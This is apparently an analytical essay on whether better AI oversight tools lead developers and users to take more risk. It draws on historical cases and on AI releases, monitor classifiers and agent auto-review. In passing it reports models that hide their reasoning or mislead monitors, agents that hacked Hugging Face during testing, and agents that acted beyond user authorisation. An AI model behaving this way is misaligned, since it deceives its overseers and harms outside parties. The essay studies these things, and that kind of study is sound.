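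Other changes can hide a gradual response completely. Hoyes notes in *Risk homeostasis theory* that it is often difficult to establish what else changed after a safety measure. Suppose a country has 100 road deaths a year and a new rule immediately cuts them to 80. Over the next five years, drivers gradually take more risks, which cancels half of that reduction. Meanwhile, other improvements lower deaths by 3% a year, the average annual fall in the US road death rate from 1920 to 2010. Deaths would continue to fall slightly every year, reaching 77 after five years. The rule would look like a lasting success, although deaths would have fallen to 69 if drivers hadn't compensated.

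The problem is worse for AI because the systems and their uses change much faster than roads do. Traeger and colleagues found that the link between PrEP and other infections was stronger in later studies, perhaps because people had become more confident in the drug. Developers may likewise grow more confident in a critique model after many releases without a serious failure.

### Hedlund's four conditions

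James Hedlund reviewed this field in a lecture published in 2000 and proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely. As Masliah restates them, people are unlikely to compensate if they don't notice the safety measure, if it doesn't affect them physically or mentally, if they have no motive to change their behaviour, or if someone tightly controls what they do.

A developer will almost certainly notice a new critique model, since its staff will have built or bought it and tested it. Drivers rarely notice safety glass, which Damn Interesting gives as an example of an improvement that doesn't alter most people's driving. Some uses of a critique model are closer to safety glass. If contractors use one to correct training data, the next model may be slightly more reliable without the people who approve releases knowing why. But they will still see the better test results and may respond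 to those.

How much an oversight tool affects a developer's behavior depends on how it is used day to day. A seat belt does very little until there is a crash, while anti-lock brakes change how a car handles whenever the driver brakes hard. A critique model is usually more like the brakes. With its help, reviewers can check more code in a day, so managers can let AI agents write more of it. A critic that ran in the background without changing anyone's workload or estimate of the risk would have a much weaker effect.

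The motive to take more risk is usually strong. Munich's taxi drivers could earn more by driving faster, and an AI developer can earn more by releasing sooner or allowing its system to do more. The motive weakens once the developer has nearly all the capability and customers it wants, which is the ceiling in Trammell's model. For example, an internal tool that every employee already uses can gain few new users.

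Control is the condition that varies most. A developer's own safety framework may limit how the developer responds to better oversight tools, but the leaders who want to release a product can often revise the framework. A law or customer contract that specifies which actions need human approval is harder to change.

By Hedlund's conditions, a developer with a new critique model is more like a Munich taxi driver than an ordinary motorist, so the offset would probably be larger than the small ones found in most road studies. But the conditions only help predict whether people will respond, not the size of the offset, which also depends on how much risk each new use adds.

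### Where the comparison with drivers fails

A driver who speeds up after fastening a seat belt still risks their own life, but if an AI system causes serious harm, most of the victims may be outside the company that deployed it. A developer that bears little of the harm may have been less cautious to begin with, so it is hard to predict from road studies how strongly developers would respond to better oversight tools.

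Seat belts and critique models also protect different people. A seat belt protects the driver, who chooses the speed, but not pedestrians, so Peltzman could expect deaths outside cars to rise as deaths inside them fell. A critique model that catches a dangerous error directly protects people outside the company. It reduces the developer's own expected loss only as far as the developer would have borne the losses from the accident, for example through a lawsuit or lost customers. A company that fears a scandal may therefore increase its risk-taking more in response to the tool than one that expects to escape the consequences.

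Drivers who become too bold also often get a warning from a near miss or minor crash. An AI developer may get no such warning before a rare but severe failure. Road studies average over millions of drivers, whereas only a handful of companies release the most capable AI systems, each through a chain of managers and committees. If riskier behavior typically offset 20% of a tool's safety benefit, but one of those companies added far more risk than the tool removed, that company could determine whether the tool had made the world safer.

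## Compare it with how organizations respond

There is less research on how organizations respond to better safety tools than on how drivers do, and much of it consists of single historical cases. But the people in some of these cases resemble AI developers more than drivers do, because they profited from risks that fell largely on others.

### The miners' safety lamp

Coal miners in the early nineteenth century worked by open flames, which could ignite firedamp, the methane that seeps out of coal. On May 25, 1812, an explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys. Three years later, the chemist Humphry Davy and the engineer George Stephenson each developed a safer lamp. Davy surrounded the flame with a cylinder of wire gauze, so firedamp that entered the lamp burned inside it without igniting the gas outside. The lamp also served as a monitor because the colour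 and shape of its flame showed how much methane was in the air, as Adams explains in *Humphry Davy and the Murder Lamp*.

According to *Safety Underground* (James, 2015), safety lamps saved lives, but they also let mines produce more coal by working deeper seams, where there was more firedamp. The owners gained from the extra coal without facing the extra gas, as the miners did. When an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95 men and boys in 1844, the inquest jury called it an accident, which meant that the owners didn't have to compensate the families. Because the owners bore so little of the loss, they had an obvious reason to use the lamps to mine more dangerous seams.

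James also reports that miners' deaths per million tons of coal in the north-east rose steeply until 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards, and then declined gradually, except in 1844. History Today's *Davy’s lamp described* reports that explosions became less common once collieries used the lamps. Gassier seams are therefore unlikely to have cancelled all of the lamps' benefit per ton of coal.

These figures don't show whether fewer miners died in total, because output was growing. Deaths per ton can also fall because each miner digs more coal, even if no miner is any safer.

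It is hard to say how many of the later deaths resulted from the owners' response to the lamp, because mines were already getting deeper before it existed. The Pitt Rivers Museum links a rise in explosions in the late eighteenth century to deeper digging, which steam engines made possible by pumping out water and hoisting loads. Owners would probably have opened some of the dangerous seams even without the lamp.

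The lamp was also imperfect. Scientific American's nineteenth-century report *English Mine Explosions* describes gauze that became red hot and set off the gas. Deaths from this defect don't count towards the offset, because they happened when the lamp worked less well than people hoped. Some miners also still used candles. Michael Faraday, who had helped Davy develop the lamp, inspected Haswell after the explosion and discovered he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder near a naked flame.

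There is more direct evidence that mine owners cut back on another protection, ventilation. In 1852 a parliamentary committee agreed that better ventilation was the best way to prevent firedamp explosions. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, owners had neglected ventilation because they relied too heavily on the Davy lamp. Ventilation probably mattered after an explosion too, since Scientific American attributed 70% of deaths in coal mines to the gas that explosions left behind.

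But ventilation also cost money, so owners had a reason to neglect it even without the lamp. After Haswell, Faraday and the geologist Charles Lyell proposed conduits to draw firedamp out of mines, and a political row over the expense helped to defeat the idea. So although the lamp is good evidence that a safety tool can change what an industry attempts, it is poor evidence that the response can cancel the tool's whole benefit.

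### Banks that traded their loans

Banks provide better data than coal mines because thousands of them report the same figures every year. A bank holds capital, money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. It can also reduce its risk by trading loans. For example, a bank that has lent heavily to local steel firms can sell some of those loans and buy loans to businesses elsewhere. If its capital and its total amount of risky loans stayed the same, the bank would be less likely to fail.

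The economists Cebenoyan and Strahan studied such banks in *Risk Management, Capital Structure and Lending at Banks* (2001), which the *Journal of Banking & Finance* published in 2004. They found that US banks that both bought and sold business loans held less capital than other banks and put a larger share of their assets into risky loans. Among banks with the same size, capital and lending, the loan traders had lower risk and higher profits. But the economists concluded that better risk management would probably make credit more available and was not likely "to reduce bank risk".

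The study has rough counterparts to both parts of the offset formula. Its comparison of banks with the same capital and lending provides an estimate of how much loan trading would lower risk if banks didn't change their behavior. Its conclusion about overall risk includes the changes banks make in response to loan trading. Together, these findings suggest an offset of around 100%, although Cebenoyan and Strahan don't calculate one.

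An early draft, *Risk Management, Capital Structure and Capital Budgeting in Financial Institutions* (2000), has preliminary figures from about 60,000 annual bank reports for 1989 to 1993. After adjusting for size and ownership, they imply the following differences for a bank with $1 billion in assets that both bought and sold loans:

| | Compared with a bank that did neither | Compared with a bank that only sold loans |
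|---|---|---|
| Capital | $15–19 million less | $3–4 million less |
| Commercial and industrial loans | At least $30 million more | About $10–15 million more |

The comparison with banks that only sold loans is more informative. A bank may sell loans because it is short of capital, in which case the low capital leads to the trading rather than the reverse. A shortage of capital is less likely to explain why a bank also buys loans. The differences in this comparison are much smaller, but in the same direction.

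They still don't prove that loan trading made banks take more risks. Managers who like risk may choose both loan trading and business lending. The draft also suggests that some banks stayed out of the market because they were badly run, or because buyers didn't trust the loans they offered. A stronger test would follow similar banks before and after some gained access to the market for reasons unrelated to their willingness to take risks.

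If the banks were compensating, they did so by making riskier loans and holding less capital to absorb losses. This may have been good for their owners and borrowers. But a regulator who had encouraged loan trading to make banks safer would have been disappointed, and would have noticed the problem only by looking at the banks' capital and lending as well as their trading.

### Decisions after a near miss

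Organizations may also take more risk after a near miss, where luck helps to prevent a failure, even though nothing has become safer. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager's ratings were about the same after a near miss as after a success, and clearly different after a failure.

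In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They did so because the situation felt less dangerous, though they may not have lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules.

This makes the effect easy to overlook. An executive might give the same probability of an accident in two successive risk reports but be more willing to approve the second release. Asking executives which projects they would approve might reveal that they had come to feel safer, while asking them to estimate how well a monitor works would reveal only whether they overrate it.

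The effect also depends on how people understand the near miss. Dillon's *Close encounters* reports that people who see a near miss with a natural disaster as proof of resilience are less likely to prepare for the next hazard than people who focus on the harm that almost happened. Suppose a monitor stops an AI agent seconds before it deletes a customer's records. Staff might report that the safeguard worked, or that the monitor missed the agent's first two steps and caught the third only because the agent paused. Both reports could be accurate, but the first would probably encourage the company to use the agent more widely.

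Leaders can influence which report gets written. NASA recognises more near misses when its leaders emphasise safety over goals such as efficiency and when they stress a project's significance, according to ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA’s tragedies*, which describes a study co-written by the business professor Peter Madsen. This supports the experiments, which can't show how strong the effect is in an organization where people discuss a near miss and may have to answer for it.

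### *Challenger* and the eroded seals

NASA had many near misses before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In her study of the disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of practices that once broke safety rules. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026) describes four mechanisms behind it: production pressure, false assurance from past success, information that doesn't reach decision-makers, and weakened independent oversight.

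Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had openly documented that the rings were eroding in flight, but NASA took each safe return as confirmation that the shuttle was safe to fly. The people who made these decisions were competent and believed they were right.

Production pressure made the belief harder to challenge. NASA had already postponed launches several times. Engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but this gradually changed, and by 1986 anyone who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. On the night of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, warned that the O-rings might fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. Vice reports that NASA manager Larry Mulloy replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?" NASA went ahead with the launch, and *Challenger* broke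 apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

By then the shuttle had flown 24 missions, but that record was only weak evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer had initially thought the risk of disaster was equally likely to be one in 100 launches or one in 1,000. The chance of 24 safe launches is 79% at the higher risk and 98% at the lower, so after seeing them the engineer should still give the higher risk a 45% chance, down from 50%. The erosion was also evidence, and it was a reason for more concern. A company that has released 24 AI models without a catastrophe has learned just as little about whether the risk per release is one in 100 or one in 1,000, and even less if each model is more capable than the last.

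The disaster happened partly because information didn't reach decision-makers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that some people among NASA's many teams and contractors knew about the risk, but NASA failed to combine what they knew. An ordinary division of labour can cause this without anyone hiding anything. But this failure explains less about the final night, when the engineers warned NASA managers directly and the managers didn't give the warning enough weight.

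The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a better example. Operators there had grown used to working around minor faults without reporting them systematically, so people who could have acted on the pattern never saw it. An AI company could repeat this mistake if engineers routinely dismissed a monitor's alarms and nobody counted the dismissals.

Oversight was also weak at NASA because safety engineers reported to the managers who were under pressure to launch. The Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer example of this mechanism.

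### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, so it put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing gradually gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings led MCAS to force down the noses of two planes, and both crashed.

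The Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to check Boeing's work, but Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on its behalf. When the agency's own engineers raised concerns, its managers overruled them. Boeing also argued to regulators, as Kroll and colleagues describe, that the system's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the version on the 737 MAX had important differences, which Boeing hadn't explained to pilots. A developer makes the same kind of mistake if it uses a monitor's record with one AI system to approve a very different one.

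Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are now at work together in AI companies, which also lack the decades of experience that Boeing could draw on. When a technology is new and has no established safety standard, the industry's current practice tends to become the standard. People then have a harder time noticing that practice has slipped, because they have no older rule to compare it with.

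### How often drift ends in disaster

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them unusually well. They acknowledge that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Suppose 1,000 organizations gradually stop following a safety rule and ten of them have a disaster. Someone who studies those ten will find drift in every case, even though only 1% of the organizations that drifted had a disaster.

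Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. And some rules should be relaxed. A company may start with strict limits because it knows little about a system, then loosen them as it gathers good evidence. From outside, this can look the same as drift until something goes wrong.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies from the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries, which found signs of drift in all five. This suggests that drift is common. If so, it is a weak predictor of disaster, since most organizations in these industries don't have one. To estimate the danger, researchers would need to follow many organizations from before any accident, including those that drifted without harm and those that noticed the drift and stopped. Until somebody does this for AI companies, the disasters are best used as a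 guide to what to look for.

### Drift and deliberate compensation

Neither *Challenger* nor the 737 MAX is a clear case of risk compensation. No new safety tool led NASA to launch in the cold. Barkett and colleagues contrast drift with the "amoral calculator" theory of accidents, in which managers break a safety rule when they calculate that they will gain more than they lose. Risk compensation is also a calculation, though it need not be amoral or break any rule. A company that compensates deliberately can name the tool that made the extra risk seem acceptable, whereas one that drifts may not realise it is taking more risk, because its idea of what is normal has changed.

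Suppose a company's monitor gives each action by an AI agent a risk score, and a person must approve any action that scores above 10. After each quarter without an incident, the team raises this threshold by 10%. Two years later it is above 21, although nobody decided to double it and the monitor hasn't improved. It would be compensation if the company had instead tested a better monitor and then raised the threshold to 21 in a single decision. The agent would have the same freedom in both cases, but the company would have evidence that this freedom was safe only in the second.

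Making a company pay for more of the harm it causes can discourage deliberate compensation, and so can a limit the company isn't free to trade away, such as a safety target in aviation or an independent risk officer's veto at a bank. Penalties do much less to prevent drift, because managers who sincerely believe nothing will go wrong don't expect to pay them. To stop drift, someone has to compare current practice with the original rule and ask what evidence justified each change. Most of what Barkett and colleagues propose, such as insulating safety staff from release deadlines, is meant to make this kind of challenge possible. But these measures wouldn't deter a company that understands the extra risk and has decided it is worth taking.

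Real cases can involve both. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities, which sounds more deliberate than the series of small changes to MCAS. One may also follow the other. A developer might give its agents a little more freedom because a new monitor has made them safer, then keep loosening the rules each time nothing goes wrong. Measuring the offset soon after the monitor was introduced would capture only the first step. To detect the later loosening, the developer would need to keep a record of its original approval, including how much extra risk it meant to accept, and check later decisions against it.

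## Look for the effect in AI companies' release decisions

The most direct evidence about AI developers comes from their releases. A release may be an example of risk compensation if safety worries were holding a model back, a new tool or safeguard eased those worries, and the company then released something more dangerous than it would have otherwise. An evaluator also has to consider whether competition, lower costs or ordinary technical progress would have led to the same release.

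The GPT-4o update that flattered users fails this test because safety worries weren't delaying it. Other cases are harder to judge because the main evidence is the company's own explanation, and a company would rather tell customers and regulators that its safeguards are ready than that a rival was about to overtake it. Statements made before the release are therefore more useful than those made afterwards. If a company announces in April what would have to change before it releases a model, and in June says that the change has happened, outsiders at least know that it didn't invent the condition after the fact.

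### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had. The company's policy required these protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that had reached a dangerous level of capability or that the company couldn't yet show was far enough below that level. When it announced the release, Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached that level.

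Classifiers checked requests to Opus 4 and its answers in real time and blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. One control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft. The protections against misuse covered only those four kinds of weapons, so they weren't designed to reduce the harm if Opus 4 was also better than its predecessor at writing scams.

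The protections clearly made it easier to release Opus 4, but their effect on risk depends on what further testing would have found. If tests would have cleared the model a month later, the protections brought the release forward by a month and made the model safer than it would otherwise have been. If tests would have shown that it needed ASL-3, Anthropic's own rules would have barred its release until the protections were ready. In that case, the protections allowed Anthropic to release a more dangerous model than the public would otherwise have had.

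There was no public delay, because Anthropic had started early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, but that the company decided to prepare it because it expected that later models might. This was sensible planning, but it makes compensation harder to detect. A company that always has its safeguards ready in time never has to postpone a release for them, so an evaluator who looks only for delays will conclude that safety never held it back.

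### One model with two levels of protection

Claude Mythos is a clearer case because Anthropic stated its condition in advance. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organizations that defend against hackers or provide critical software. It said it hoped to offer the same capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards it described as "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

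The new safeguards were mostly classifiers. When one detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is one that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

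Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the controls in over 99% of cases. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had disputed how serious the weakness was. The company and the government had therefore examined the same safeguards and disagreed about whether they were good enough.

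Weak safeguards may not have been the only obstacle to a general release in April. The earlier model, Mythos Preview, cost customers more than twice as much as Fable 5, so it may have been too expensive for a general release even with stronger safeguards.

The release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026 helps separate these explanations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer it to all users, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Because the two versions launched together, at the same price and against the same competitors, the difference in safeguards explains why only Fable is available to everyone, rather than cost or competition.

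But the comparison doesn't show what Anthropic would have done without safeguards. It might have sold the public only weaker models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. Or it might have given in to competitive pressure and released the stronger model unprotected, in which case the safeguards were a clear gain.

The safeguards also now have to contain a more capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on one cybersecurity test, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. If Fable's classifiers miss the same share of dangerous requests as before, each missed request can now do more harm.

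Anthropic has meanwhile relaxed another protection. In June it announced that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. By November it was letting eligible customers use Fable 5.2 with no data retention until it finished a system for monitoring data on the customers' own infrastructure. Customer pressure could explain this change, although weakening one protection while strengthening others also fits risk compensation. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was responding to criticism of its models' cost, data sharing and refusals. A company may take more risk to satisfy its customers without believing that it has become any safer.

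### OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities, and it also introduced new safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that it would soon release the model broadly, though at first only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities.

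OpenAI now had better evidence that Astra was dangerous, so something else must have persuaded it to go ahead. The restriction to trusted testers is an obvious candidate because it makes the public version less dangerous, but OpenAI could presumably have imposed that limit on access in August without any new tool. The new safety practices and commercial pressure may also have mattered. Axios reported that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to convince investors that it was growing fast. An outsider can't tell how much each factor contributed without the company's internal assessments from before and after the delay.

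### Releases that no new safeguard explains

Some companies have released models without waiting for better safeguards. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from the records of the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classed it as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the company's own framework this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The same month, Google released an updated reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said safety evaluations of the older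 model covered the update, then that Google had run additional ones. In 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, arguing that the rule didn't apply to coding models.

None of these companies needed a new oversight tool to go ahead. If Gallagher's account is right, they weren't holding back much, so a better tool would simply have made their models safer. But all three examples predate Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, so they are weak evidence about restraint today.

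Competition alone can also explain a deployment. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

Gallagher also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Better safeguards might ease the pressure, because a company can then admit that a model would be dangerous without them and still release it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A rise in releases of models that their developers class as dangerous may therefore be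 partly due to developers becoming more candid.

### What would show that total risk rose

In the Mythos case, safeguards very probably enabled a wider release. The safeguards also make the model safer, so whether the release raised total risk depends on how well they work.

Suppose a company sells a weak model that has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a serious attack. It also has a strong model, which it doesn't sell because the chance would be 20%. It then develops a classifier that cuts the risk from either model by 90%. If it kept selling the weak model, the risk would fall to 0.1%. Instead it replaces the weak model with the strong one, and the risk rises to 2%, an offset of 211%.

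If the classifier cuts the risk by 99%, the same decision leaves a risk of 0.2%, and the offset is about 19%. The break-even point is a cut of 95%, which leaves the risk at 1%. The company could publish an identical announcement in every case.

We can't tell from published tests which side of such a line a real classifier is on. A classifier that blocks one jailbreak 99% of the time may block others much less often. If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, that is only modest evidence that the classifier will stop attackers who have years to look, or who need an answer to just one question.

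A stronger model may also prevent some harm. Anthropic reports that its partners used Mythos-class models to secure critical software. This should make some attacks less likely to succeed, whichever model the attacker uses. Researchers estimating total risk have to subtract this benefit.

To show that total risk rose, an evaluator would have to compare the release with what the company would have done without the safeguard. The best evidence of what it would have done is a company plan, written before the safeguard existed, for which model to sell, to whom and when. An independent reviewer could then estimate the risk of both the planned and actual releases, using the same method and counting harm across all users.

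Waiting for actual disasters would take too long. Suppose a model contributed to one serious attack every two years. The chance of an attack in any given 19 days would be less than 3%, so finding no attacks during Fable 5's 19-day absence from the market in June would reveal almost nothing, even though the model was available before and after. Dangerous requests that get past the classifiers are probably much more common. A company could estimate their number by checking a random sample of traffic, and report the total each month with an assessment of how much harm they could have done.

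### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is a rare published attempt by a developer to estimate the risk from its own models. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "low". METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined this conclusion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

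METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

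Anthropic's own argument also relies on its models having limited capabilities. Its first claim in the report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic judges its protections only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned across most situations without anyone knowing.

METR's reason for agreeing matters for risk compensation because a company that credits its safeguards for its good record may deploy a stronger model with only slightly better protections. The company would then lose its main protection, which was the weaker model's limited ability to cause harm. Suppose a model would succeed in 1% of its attempts to cause serious harm, and safeguards stop half of the attempts before they can succeed. Then 0.5% of attempts end in harm. If a stronger model would succeed in 10% of its attempts, safeguards must stop 95% of them to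 keep the rate at 0.5%.

The company may also be slow to notice that capabilities are no longer limited. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic admits it is less confident in its assessment of one internal model because its most concrete tests no longer detect increases in capability. METR examined a related part of the report in November, with much more access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

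### Whether companies are holding back now

In 2024, a reader of Trammell's article doubted that AI developers were holding back much. Trammell largely agreed but expected them to hold back more over time. There is now good evidence that they are holding back more.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reports that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. In internal tests, these models have been difficult or even impossible to control. Some hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it, which weakens one of the main oversight tools companies have relied on. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies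 to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

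These sources are anonymous, and executives, not worried employees, decide what to release. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. But the companies' actions fit the account, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI slowed Astra in August.

Serious incidents seem to have added to this caution. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into internal systems during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to one source, the hack changed how AI companies thought about building more powerful models safely. If so, caution could fade after a long period without incidents, even if the models are no safer.

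There is less sign that companies restrain their internal use of models. In August Anthropic had no plans to release its "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, but its staff already used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, so keeping Model 2 off the market isn't evidence of caution. According to Axios, Anthropic also said that month that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, so it saw good safeguards as a substitute for holding back.

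Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore probably holding some of their strongest models back from the public, at least partly for safety reasons, and both have linked wider release to better protections. A better oversight tool could remove this restraint quickly, because the companies have already trained the models and wouldn't need months to build something riskier. The main condition for strong compensation now appears to be met for these two companies' public releases.

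The condition less clearly holds for internal use, or at a company like xAI that has been less willing to wait. A new tool may not remove outside restrictions, such as the export controls on Fable 5, unless officials also accept that the tool works.

The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one shows roughly how much more capable its public models could become as soon as a better oversight tool arrived. Some of the gap would exist anyway, because companies test models before release and never intend to sell some of them. An evaluator can ask which unreleased models the company is holding back until it has better safeguards, and how good those safeguards would have to be.

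## Measure the effect in the freedom given to AI agents

An AI company makes only a few major releases a year, and each has several possible explanations. People who use AI agents decide far more often how much risk to take. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files. Its user can approve each step, have another program check the steps, or let the agent run unchecked, and the software usually records the choice.

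These records are extensive enough for an analyst to compare people who have a new oversight tool with similar people who don't have it yet. For one report, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. Engineers make most of the decisions in these records, so a small offset among them wouldn't prove that the executives who approve releases also respond weakly. But this comparison is the best place to start, because nobody can run it on a single release.

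### From approving every action to reviewing a few

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each command or file edit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, when the company published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, which suggests they read plans more carefully.

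A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. By June, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier that checks potentially harmful actions before they run. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

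*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change that OpenAI made in April. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally runs in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a second model, rather than a person, now reviews the request. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

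OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this arrangement changes only the reviewer and leaves the agent's formal limits the same. An analyst who looked only at Codex's permissions would therefore see no difference, although people now decide on three requests instead of 720.

Whether automatic review is riskier depends on what each person did before. Trębacz and colleagues report that constant approval requests pushed some users into a mode with no sandbox. Those users get more oversight if they switch to automatic review, but a user who read every request carefully may get less. When auto mode launched, its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly have been from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement on having no checks but "arguably a regression"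 from careful manual approval.

### What users do as they gain experience

In February 2026, before these changes, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

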